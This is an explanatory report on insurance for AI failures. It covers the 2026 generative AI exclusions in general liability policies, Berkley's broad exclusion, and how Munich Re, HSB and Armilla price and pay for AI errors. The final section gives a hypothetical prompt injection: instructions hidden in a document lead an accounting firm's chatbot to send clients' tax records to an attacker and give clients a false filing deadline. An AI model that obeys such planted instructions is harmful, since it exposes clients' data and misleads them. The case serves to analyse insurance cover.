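# Insurance for AI failures and the generative AI exclusions in general liability policies

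## What the standard AI exclusions remove from general liability policies

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance is the standard policy that US businesses buy against claims by outsiders, such as a customer hurt by a product or a competitor who sues over an advertisement. Most insurers base it on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, that wording has included optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. A business whose insurer attaches the broadest exclusion loses cover for injuries, property damage and defamation that generative AI helps to cause. A few specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures, but these may not pay for the same losses.

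### How a general liability policy works

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays damages that the business owes for bodily injury or property damage. Coverage B pays damages for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of offenses that includes libel, slander, disparaging a competitor's goods and infringing a copyright in an advertisement. The policy usually limits the damages the insurer will pay for each accident and sets an aggregate limit for the whole policy period. The insurer also has to defend the lawsuit, and under the standard form the legal fees don't count toward these limits. Insurers change the standard form by adding pages called endorsements, including exclusions, which remove coverage.

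Coverage A applies only to accidents, which limits what it covers for a technology company even without an AI exclusion. In April 2026, Delaware judge Sheldon K. Rennie ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. The suits described deliberate acts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The ruling rested on the policies' basic terms, not on the new AI forms.

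Three hypothetical losses illustrate the boundaries. In loss 1, a company that sells wall shelving uses a language model to write installation instructions. The instructions name the wrong anchor for plasterboard, and a shelf falls and injures a customer. In loss 2, the same company publishes AI-written advertising that falsely claims a rival's shelves failed a safety test, and the rival sues for defamation. In loss 3, an accounting firm's chatbot gives a client the wrong filing deadline, and the client pays a penalty without any bodily injury or property damage occurring.

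The second and third resemble real cases. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes insurers citing a lawsuit in which the company Wolf River Electric accuses Google of defaming it through AI-generated search summaries. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a case in which Air Canada lost CAD 812 over a false answer from its chatbot.

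An ordinary CGL policy would normally cover loss 1 under Coverage A. It would also cover loss 2 under Coverage B, provided the company did not know the advertisement was false. Neither part covers loss 3, because the client's loss is purely financial. For that, the accounting firm would need errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which pays for clients' financial losses from faulty professional work. Technology E&O covers such losses from faulty technology products and services.

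### Silent cyber, then silent AI

Until 2026 the standard CGL form did not mention AI. If a model wrote the bad instructions in loss 1, the insurer owed the same as if an employee had written them. Insurance lawyers call this silent AI cover, because the policy neither grants nor excludes it expressly. In October 2025, according to CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, still listed injury and property damage from AI defects as insurable under CGL and product liability policies. But insurers had not charged for this cover. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

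Something similar happened with hacking. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that about twenty years ago insurers found that their standard property and casualty policies were covering data breaches nobody had priced. They responded by adding cyber exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. Customers were slow to notice the change. In July 2026, *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* (Karg, 2026) still described businesses that had assumed for years that general liability might cover digital risks.

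Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when Verisk's ISO dealt with cyber risk in the CGL form, but no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer, generally under filed forms and rates) replaces the AI cover that the exclusions remove, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

### The three Verisk ISO forms

Insurers asked for the exclusions, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a briefing from Big “I”, the US association of independent insurance agents. Verisk's ISO published them in July 2025. A circular on August 5 supplied final copies of the general liability endorsements (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The forms became available on January 1, 2026, and insurers choose whether to attach any of them to a given policy.

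- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It therefore cuts into both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 makes the same cut in Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from a separate products and completed operations policy, which some businesses buy for harm from goods already sold or jobs already finished. It does not alter an ordinary CGL policy, where Coverage A already includes such harm and CG 40 47 is the form that would remove it.

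| | CGL with no AI exclusion | CGL with CG 40 47 | CGL with CG 40 48 | Separate products policy with CG 35 08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 1: AI-written instructions injure a customer | Covered | Removed | Covered | Removed |
| Loss 2: AI-written advertising defames a rival | Covered | Removed | Removed | Never covered |
| Loss 3: chatbot's answer costs a client money | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered |

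So CG 40 47 removes coverage for the first two losses. The gap in coverage for the third existed before any AI exclusion.

All three forms define generative AI broadly, as any machine learning system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", according to PropertyCasualty360. Examples include text, images, audio, video and code, but the definition is not limited to these. Verisk adapted it from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body.

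The word "responses" in CG 40 47 is ambiguous. To explain why insurers worry about AI, Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before any human notices, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. The form doesn't settle whether those claims are excluded. The system sorts parts into pass and fail and produces no text or pictures, but an insurer could argue that a pass mark is a response.

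### How far "arising out of" can reach

The exclusion in CG 40 47 is a single sentence for each coverage. The assault and battery exclusion that Verisk's ISO wrote for the same January 2026 release lists negligent hiring, training, supervision and several other grounds for liability. The AI form has no such list, so its scope depends almost entirely on how the words "arising out of" are read.

Courts generally read that phrase broadly. Crawford (2026) explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that it requires only a causal connection, not direct causation, so even a claim with a tangential link to generative AI could fall within the exclusion. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, told Rosanes that a contractor might use AI for one estimate or design decision and lose cover if that work contributes to a later claim. Gallagher,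 a large insurance broker, gives an example close to loss 1 in its alert *What construction companies should know*. An AI-assisted shop drawing contains an error, staff review and approve it, and a structure fails. The insurer may still argue that the loss arises out of generative AI. Gallagher adds that the exclusion might apply even if a vendor or consultant's AI was involved and the insured business never used it.

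The exclusion plausibly applies if the model wrote only the sentence of the shelving instructions that named the wrong anchor. But if the model wrote everything except that sentence, its work did not cause the injury, and the insurer's argument is much weaker.

Policyholders' lawyers can also point out that courts construe exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* lists situations in which courts have found cover despite broad wording, including when an injury could have happened without the excluded conduct and when a lawsuit mixes excluded and covered allegations. For example, the injured customer in loss 1 might also allege that the steel was weak. In most states the insurer must defend the entire suit if any part of it is potentially covered, and for a small company the cost of the defense may matter as much as the damages.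 A second argument is that an exclusion may not "swallow" the cover that the policy promises. This argument would be strongest for a business that uses AI in nearly everything it does. It would be fairly weak for the shelving company, because its policy would still cover accidents that don't involve AI, such as a fire that spreads from its warehouse to a neighbor's.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

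The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other policies: directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders over how they run it; E&O insurance; and fiduciary insurance, for people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an article by policyholders' lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints the full text. It excludes any claim that stems from the "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. It also lists failures to detect AI content made by others, inadequate AI training or procedures, statements a company makes about its AI, and promises made by a chatbot.

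Berkley's definition is also wider. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which includes a credit-scoring model that might fall outside Verisk's definition. CSIS reads the word "alleged" in the exclusion to mean that an insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved. The Hunton lawyers expect insurers to use the wording first against shareholder suits over exaggerated claims about AI, and they doubt that brokers, claims handlers and judges will agree on what the definition means.

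The accounting firm in loss 3 never had cover for the chatbot's mistake under its CGL policy. It may well have had cover under its E&O policy, but Berkley's exclusion would remove it.

### How far the exclusions have spread

Insurers began filing Verisk's forms with state regulators a month after publication, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the largest published count, by Trades Coverage, of 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been none. Rosanes also reports that by April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the Verisk forms or their own equivalents.

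That headline goes beyond the evidence. Each record shows that an insurer has filed a form in one state, not how many customers have it. An insurer that files in every state could generate dozens of records without ever adding the form to a policy. According to CSIS, AIG has no current plans to use the exclusion it secured. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. The records also aren't all for CGL policies. The Trades Coverage count includes E&O and small-business packages, and the data firm Insuraviews found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a primary policy's limit runs out.

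The count can also understate how widely the exclusions are used. One record may correspond to thousands of policies, and surplus lines insurers, which take risks that licensed insurers decline, generally don't file their forms with states. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Nobody seems to have published how many policies include them.

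Regulators have done little to block AI exclusions. The Information reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, using data through April 21, put approvals at just over 41% and disapprovals at under 1%. The rest were presumably pending, withdrawn or in states where insurers can use a form without waiting for a decision, so the lower approval rate doesn't indicate stricter regulators. States' reasons for rejecting AI exclusions included overbroad language, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

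Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* announced plans to add generative AI exclusion options to its farm program and its businessowners program, the package policy for small firms.

### The dispute over broad exclusions

Lam defends the forms on the grounds that they keep insurers in the market. An underwriter who cannot exclude an exposure that nobody knows how to price "might just walk away from the risk", he told Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). On this view, the shelving company is better off with a CGL policy that excludes AI than with no CGL policy. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, sees the forms as a step towards defining and pricing AI risk.

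John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that much AI risk is an old risk in a new form, and that it will be impossible to "unbundle" AI from the chain of causes behind a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for policyholders, predicts that insurers will use vague wording to deny traditional claims in which AI played only an incidental part, and advises businesses to negotiate exceptions for incidental use.

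Brokers, policyholders' lawyers and Verisk all have clients to serve, but Studer's point is hard to rebut from the wording of CG 40 47, which sets no threshold for how much AI use triggers the exclusion. Lam's argument justifies some exclusion when an insurer would otherwise refuse the business, but it makes a weaker case for applying the broadest form to a company whose only AI is a drafting tool.

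Policyholders can also use the forms to argue that older policies without the exclusion covered some AI losses. PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes the forms as clarifying that the CGL program never contemplated AI exposure, but it also says that attaching one will generally reduce coverage. Crawford and Policyholder Pulse both argue that if there was coverage to reduce, the older policies must have provided it.

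No court appears to have interpreted any of the three forms yet. Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there had been no bellwether case on AI exclusions, and Lyons, writing in December, still expects the coverage disputes to come later. Disputes take time to develop because most CGL policies apply to injury that happens during the policy period. For a dispute over CG 40 47 to arise, an insurer must attach the form, an injury must then occur, and the insurer must refuse to pay the resulting claim. McMullin expects the first litigation to be over E&O and D&O policies, where the disputed wording may be closer to Berkley's than Verisk's.

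## Munich Re's cover for models that miss a performance target

Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), began selling cover for AI errors in 2018, about seven years before the Verisk ISO exclusions took effect. Its product, aiSure, mainly pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. A general liability policy pays when an outsider has a legal claim, so the two overlap less than readers of their marketing might think.

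The policy found few takers at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021. The first contract covered an anti-fraud model. The company insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

### What aiSure pays for

One form of aiSure insures a vendor's performance guarantee. The vendor promises customers that its model will reach a certain level of performance, and owes them compensation if it doesn't. Munich Re covers what the vendor owes. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a fraud detection model guaranteed to catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.

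Barker, a client listed in Munich Re's *aiSure™*, uses AI to value luxury assets that lenders accept as collateral. It guarantees its valuations and pays the difference if they are wrong. If Barker valued a painting at $50,000 and it turned out to be worth $40,000, the lender could claim up to $10,000, depending on the terms of the guarantee. Munich Re covers Barker for those payments. Without insurance, a lender could collect only what a young company had the money to pay.

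The other main form covers a company's own losses from AI it uses. For example, a carmaker that uses a model for final quality control might insure against the model's error rate rising past a threshold, which would let substandard cars reach customers. In another example, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and Munich Re covers the loss if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

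Both forms can pay out even if the model's developers did everything right. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the cover as having "no legal liability element". Munich Re also offers separate liability covers for lawsuits. The white paper limits these to claims of discrimination, while the FAQ adds "other liabilities arising from AI use and creation" and describes a policy for copyright claims over AI output.

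In February 2026 the Bermuda insurer Mosaic began selling a version of aiSure, mainly to AI vendors. It offers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, and Mosaic underwrites the policies using Munich Re's technical methods. Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) calls the structure "parametric-like", meaning that claims are settled using measured performance data, without a long investigation. A claim does not require proof of negligence. Technology E&O and cyber policies still cover negligent deployment, outages and data breaches.

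Mosaic writes a separate threshold into each policy. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, gave three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud tool that catches 98% of frauds. Bertram said the concept already had claims experience but gave no figures.

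### From test results to a premium

Most insurers price a risk from past claims, but AI has produced few. Michael Berger, Munich Re's head of AI insurance, argues that insurers can use a model's test results instead, because robust testing shows how often the model errs (Urosevic, *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*).

Suppose a vendor promises a bank that its model will catch 98% of frauds. The bank faces 1,000 frauds a year, so the promise allows 20 misses. The vendor pays $1,000 for each miss beyond 20, and an insurer covers those payments.

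The parties first have to choose a performance measure and a threshold. The contract has to define a fraud and specify who counts the misses and when. Emerj, a research firm that interviewed Berger, lists incentives to report results truthfully among the design problems. The threshold has a large effect on the price. If the model's true miss rate is 1.5%, a promise to catch every fraud would cost an average of $15,000 a year, compared with about $206 for a promise to catch 98%.

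The insurer then examines the model. *Insuring AI*, a 2023 presentation to actuaries by Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, divides this examination into two parts. A process review covers the training data, the training itself, and how the vendor monitors and updates the model. A data review covers stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases. The test cases should resemble the bank's actual frauds, and the vendor must not have used them to train the model.

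Munich Re then estimates the model's future errors. Its researchers and university colleagues have published two papers on how to do this, and Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* confirms that the company uses its research in its pricing. Both papers reverse conformal prediction, an existing statistical technique. Conformal prediction normally starts with a confidence level, such as 95%, and finds a range wide enough to contain the true answer that often. An insurance contract already fixes the range, such as within 10% of a sale price, so the unknown is how often the true answer will fall outside it.

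Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, apply this to models that predict a number. In the simplest case, the estimate is roughly the share of held-out test predictions that missed by more than the allowed amount. They prove that, on average, the standard version of their method does not understate the failure rate, provided the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the method accounts for any change in the inputs. They tested four kinds of model on simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 points, and on average the estimates overstated the failure rate. Because the guarantee is an average over all inputs, the method could still understate the risk for a customer with unusual cases.

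*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) deals with models that assign a category, such as fraud or not fraud. Such models usually report a confidence score with each answer, but the scores are often too high, and an insurer that trusted them would charge too little. The researchers compared several corrections on five image datasets, and none was best in every case. The conformal method generally avoided understating the risk, but it could overstate it considerably on datasets with many categories. Another method, isotonic regression, was often more accurate but usually understated the risk. An insurer would probably prefer a method that overstates the risk, although overstating it too much makes the policy hard to sell.

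The insurer can now convert errors into payouts. If each fraud has the same independent chance of slipping through, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The expected payout is $1,000 times the average number of misses beyond 20, counting years with 20 or fewer as zero:

Expected payout = $1,000 × Σ (k − 20) × P(k misses), summed from k = 21 to 1,000

| True miss rate | Average misses | Chance of any payout | Average misses beyond 20 | Expected payout |
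|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 15 | 8% | 0.206 | $206 |
| 2.0% | 20 | 44% | 1.76 | $1,760 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 82% | 5.36 | $5,360 |

A model whose underlying miss rate equals the promised rate still costs the insurer an average of $1,760 a year, because the insurer pays out when chance pushes misses above that rate and gets nothing back when they fall below it. If the miss rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, the expected payout is 26 times as large.

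The premium therefore needs loadings, which are amounts added for expenses, profit and the chance that the estimate is wrong. Munich Re ties its premium to the model's robustness but does not seem to have published a formula for the loadings. The estimate can be wrong if, for example, the test was small. If the model missed 6 of 400 test frauds, its measured miss rate is 1.5%, but a model with a true miss rate of 2.5% would miss 6 or fewer about 13% of the time.

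Errors may also come in clusters. A model that misses one new type of fraud will keep missing it until someone notices. If its miss rate is 0.5% in half of all years and 2.5% in the other half, the average is still 1.5%, but the expected payout rises from $206 to about $2,680. Berger has said that standard actuarial assumptions, including the law of large numbers, do not hold for AI errors. The binomial figures are better read as a minimum premium than as a realistic one.

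### Why drift breaks the estimate

All of this assumes that next year's cases will resemble the test cases. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways in which they may not.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the fraud model misses 1% of ordinary card frauds and 6% of account takeovers, in which a criminal logs in as the customer. If takeovers make up 10% of frauds, the overall miss rate is 1.5%. If they grow to 30%, the miss rate rises to 2.5%, although the model has become no worse at detecting either type.

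An insurer that knows the new mix can correct for it by tripling the weight of each tested takeover and multiplying the weight of each card fraud by seven-ninths. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of correction by gradually shifting their simulated inputs. Under a strong shift, the uncorrected estimates understated the risk on average, while the reweighted ones remained conservative but varied much more. However, the researchers assumed they knew exactly how the inputs had shifted, whereas an insurer has to set its premium before it knows how fraud will change.

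Concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, is harder to deal with. If criminals learn to imitate a customer's normal spending, for example, the kinds of transactions that used to be safe may now be fraudulent. Old test data contain no examples of this, so reweighting them doesn't help. The proof by Singh and colleagues assumes that the relationship stays fixed. Ghandwani and colleagues acknowledge that most practical problems involve drift and that their method still needs extending to handle it.

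Insurers therefore set the loading for drift partly by judgment. An insurer that saw an 80% chance of the miss rate staying at 1.5% and a 20% chance of it rising to 2.5% would expect to pay about $1,240 a year, six times the estimate without drift. Munich Re takes on this risk for some clients. Its cover for MKIII, which sells a loan decision model to credit unions, includes losses from data drift and from changes in borrowers' behavior.

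### Extending the method to generative AI

A fraud model is either right or wrong about a transaction, once the facts are known. A language model can answer a question in many acceptable ways, and a reader may not notice a false statement until later. Its accuracy also varies between tasks, so its results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another.

The white paper's solution is to narrow the problem until it resembles the older one. The insurer and the vendor choose a single task, restrict the topics and format of the queries, and agree in advance on what counts as a hallucination, false information or harmful content. They then test the model on a representative sample of queries. Where the data are too sensitive for that, as in medicine or law, they may instead test the model continuously with human feedback. The policy pays if damage occurs and the model has missed its agreed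 threshold.

This could work for the accounting firm's chatbot in loss 3, because the insurer can check a filing deadline against the correct answer. It suits a general-purpose assistant much less well. It is also hard to express defamation of a rival in an advertisement as an error rate, because courts decide it case by case. Munich Re sees a similar difficulty with discrimination, because a user can still lose a lawsuit even if the model meets the agreed fairness measure.

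The vendor often doesn't control the underlying model, either. Many applications run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose system that another company owns and may change without much notice. The white paper calls for closer monitoring in such cases and lists three possible responses: pausing the cover when performance drops or seems likely to, changing the threshold, or changing the price. These terms protect the insurer from drift by returning some of the risk to the customer. A policy that the insurer can pause when the model gets worse is worth considerably less than one that has fixed terms for a full year.

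### HSB's liability policy for small businesses

In March 2026, HSB, a US insurer owned by Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance that has no performance threshold. It covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury resulting from a business's use of AI. CG 40 47 removes the same categories of harm from a general liability policy, and HSB presents the cover on its product page as a response to the ISO exclusions.

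One of the announcement's examples closely resembles loss 1. An employee of an appliance retailer uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the resulting leak causes extensive water damage. In another example, an AI-controlled heating and cooling system leaves condensation on a floor and a visitor slips. That system may not count as generative AI under Verisk's definition, in which case HSB's cover is wider than the exclusion in this respect. HSB's cover may also be narrower than the exclusion, because the announcement refers to injury from "the insured's use of AI", whereas Gallagher warns that the exclusion could apply when only a vendor or consultant used AI. A business in that position might have no cover under either policy.

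The announcement says that HSB will add the cover to the business policies of partner insurers, "pending approval by insurance regulators", and will not sell it directly to businesses. The need for approval suggests an admitted product, but the announcement does not call it admitted or establish that any state had approved it. It also names no partner insurer, price or limit.

HSB's cover casts doubt on the claim, cited earlier, that no admitted product replaces the excluded cover. Rosanes makes that broad claim in the article's subheading, but Trades Coverage found only that there was no admitted standalone product for contractors. HSB's cover is added to another policy, so it does not contradict that finding. A business whose insurer works with HSB may be able to replace much of what CG 40 47 removes, if its state has approved the form. State filings would settle whether the broad claim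 is true.

### The three losses

| | aiSure | HSB's AI liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1: AI-written instructions injure a customer | Not normally | Yes |
| Loss 2: AI-written advertising defames a rival | Not normally | Yes |
| Loss 3: chatbot's answer costs a client money | Possibly, if insured for accuracy | No |

HSB's announcement expressly includes bodily injury and libel, so the first two answers are fairly secure, subject to the policy's limit and exclusions. Loss 3 falls outside all three categories.

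Whether aiSure would cover these losses depends on what the parties negotiated. The shelving company in loss 1 could recover if the vendor had guaranteed the accuracy of the language model's instructions and agreed to cover customers' legal liabilities. Munich Re says it backs such guarantees, but a small company using an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to have one. One of Munich Re's tailored liability covers might pay for loss 2, although its published examples concern discrimination and copyright, not defamation.

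Loss 3 fits this cover best, but one wrong deadline may not trigger a payout. If the policy allows the chatbot to be wrong 2% of the time, a single mistake could fall within that allowance and the firm would receive nothing. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small errors that add up. A guarantee that every answer will be correct would cover a single mistake, but at a much higher premium.

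### Will businesses buy the cover back?

HSB's product depends on businesses paying to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. In *AI liability emerges as "the new cyber" for SMEs*, Snape reports that Timothy Zeilman, HSB's head of product ownership, compares AI liability with the early days of cyber risk. Munich Re's white paper predicts "a broad demand for insuring GenAI", but it bases this on the technology's risks and notes that traditional policies seldom excluded AI when it was written. Berger has been more cautious about the exclusions and expects insurers to gradually sort AI risks into those they keep in existing policies, those they exclude and those they cover separately.

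Munich Re has a commercial interest in the prediction, and aiSure's slow start shows that offering a product doesn't create demand for it. The exclusions give businesses a new reason to buy AI insurance, but that reason applies mostly to HSB's policy, because a guarantee of a fraud model's accuracy cannot replace lost cover for injuries and defamation.

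## Armilla's AI liability policy and its backing at Lloyd's

Armilla, a Toronto startup founded in 2020, sells a policy that falls between aiSure and HSB's liability insurance. It pays for claims that outsiders bring against a business, but payment can also depend on whether the business's AI performed worse than expected.

Armilla is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which many separate insurers take on risks. This means some of those insurers have authorized Armilla to sell policies on their behalf. Armilla assesses the customer's AI, sets the price and issues the policy, while Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex carry the risk, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Chaucer leads the agreement that gives Armilla its authority, and Insurance Journal reported in 2025 that Chaucer had also sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder.

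### From a warranty to a liability policy

Armilla designed two products in 2023 at Lloyd's Lab, the market's startup accelerator, according to *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's. The first was a warranty that pays the buyer of a model if the model misses agreed levels of performance or fairness. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets the limit at the model's annual cost and the premium at 3% to 5% of the subscription, plus $10,000 to $20,000 for an assessment. A company paying $200,000 a year for a hiring model would pay a premium of $6,000 to $10,000. It could recover at most $200,000, even if the model's errors cost it $2 million.

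The term sheet also excludes several kinds of failure, including those caused by cyberattacks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make the model fail) or changes the vendor makes to the model after the assessment.

Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners told Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, that the warranty pays without a lawsuit, whereas a customer has to sue the technology provider to collect under ordinary errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. But a refund is little help to a model's buyer if the buyer's own customers sue.

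Armilla launched its liability policy on April 30, 2025, eight months before the Verisk ISO exclusions took effect. At first, it argued that existing policies did not mention AI or paid too little. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article, quotes a broker's example of a $5 million technology policy that pays only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. By January 2026, when Armilla (2026) announced a higher limit of $25 million per organization, the spread of exclusions had become the main selling point. The $25 million is an aggregate limit, and each model can be insured for up to $5 million, so a company with one chatbot cannot use the full amount.

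Armilla still sells the warranty, backed by Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) explains that vendors use the warranty to back promises about performance, and the liability policy to back indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from claims. It describes a voice-agent startup that needed AI insurance before a call center would approve its contract, and a seller of image and video models that needed copyright cover to close its first seven-figure deal. These are Armilla's own anecdotes, but they suggest that large customers have started to ask specifically for AI insurance, creating demand that doesn't depend on the CGL exclusions.

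### What triggers a payment

According to Armilla (2025), the policy covers legal costs and liabilities when the "underperformance" of an AI application leads to damages. Underperformance means that the application fails to perform as intended or produces critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies.

A typical E&O policy has a negligence trigger, meaning that a client alleges the firm made a careless mistake in its work. The model's usual accuracy matters only as evidence. aiSure can pay when a model misses its target, even if no one makes a legal claim. Armilla's policy, as the company described it at launch, requires both a claim from an outsider and a model that has underperformed, but the underperformance doesn't have to be anyone's fault.

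The Financial Times article gives the only published example of a fall in accuracy that might trigger cover, in which a chatbot goes from giving correct information 95% of the time to 85%. The insurer would have to judge that the AI had fallen below initial expectations, and a single mistake would not be enough. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss from its chatbot's false answer on the same condition.

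This condition creates the same problem for loss 3 as aiSure's threshold does. If the accounting firm's chatbot is still as accurate as when Armilla assessed it, the firm may get nothing for the wrong deadline, even though its client has a good claim.

The example also doesn't specify how large the fall must be or how anyone would measure it. If a reviewer checks 100 answers, a chatbot that is still 95% accurate will get eight or more wrong about 13% of the time. A measured accuracy of 92% would therefore be weak evidence of a decline, but 85% would be hard to explain by chance.

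Armilla may have loosened the condition since. It now gives three example claims, only one of which mentions a numerical threshold. In that one, a purchasing agent falls below an order-accuracy "Model Metric" listed in the policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. In another, a lender's model misclassifies applicants after its input data shift, and a partner bank claims for its losses. In the third, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers bring a class action, and the policy pays the settlement. That example doesn't require the chatbot to have become less accurate. Some policies may contain a metric while others don't. Armilla says that cover depends on the wording it issues.

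### What Armilla tests and how it prices

Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, said the company can estimate a model's probability of failure instead of relying on claims history (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). This is essentially Munich Re's approach applied to a broader policy.

The most detailed public example of Armilla's testing concerns a warranty for a loan model sold by MKIII, which is also a Munich Re client. Before insuring the model, Armilla assessed its performance, fairness and robustness and measured its accuracy across different kinds of borrowers. For the liability policy, Armilla combines a technical review of each system with data from its own AI Risk Hub. In American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Ramakrishnan described the review as a "non-intrusive, external evaluation" of a model's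 reliability and governance. Armilla had carried out more than 500 evaluations by January 2026. According to Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, the company also accepts evidence from other assessors, including alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard unrelated to Verisk's ISO.

Poor results can make a system uninsurable. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his company would not cover systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown. Armilla says that measured performance, controls and governance also affect the price and terms, but it has not published:

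- the premium for any liability policy, or a formula for calculating one
- the score a system needs to qualify
- how much a better result lowers the premium or raises the limit
- the deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays

The warranty's rate of 3% to 5% is a poor guide to the missing premium, because a warranty can never pay more than the model's annual cost and a lawsuit can cost many times that. Accuracy tests give an insurer only part of what it needs to price lawsuits, because they don't measure how often wrong answers lead to claims. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, which adds 10,000 wrong answers. At an average of $50,000 per claim, the decline adds $50,000 to the insurer's expected costs if one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, and $500,000 if one in 1,000 does.

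Armilla also advertises that it can provide cover within 24 hours. That leaves little time for new tests, so some customers presumably supply existing evidence or receive a much lighter review.

### Vanguard AI and a manipulated chatbot

A business with both cyber insurance and AI insurance may find each insurer arguing that the other should pay. In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, which pairs Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover with Armilla's liability policy. Chaucer's part covers losses from data breaches, business interruption and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers erroneous outputs, underperforming models and the actions of AI agents. The limits are separate, at least $25 million for AI and $10 million for cyber, so AI claims do not use up the cyber cover. When an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance allocate the claims "by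 harm", according to Armilla (2026).

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document that the accounting firm's chatbot reads. The instructions make the chatbot send clients' tax records to the attacker and tell other clients that a filing deadline has moved. The leak costs the firm $400,000 in claims and notices to clients. Clients who missed the real deadline claim $150,000, and the firm loses $50,000 of income while the chatbot is offline.

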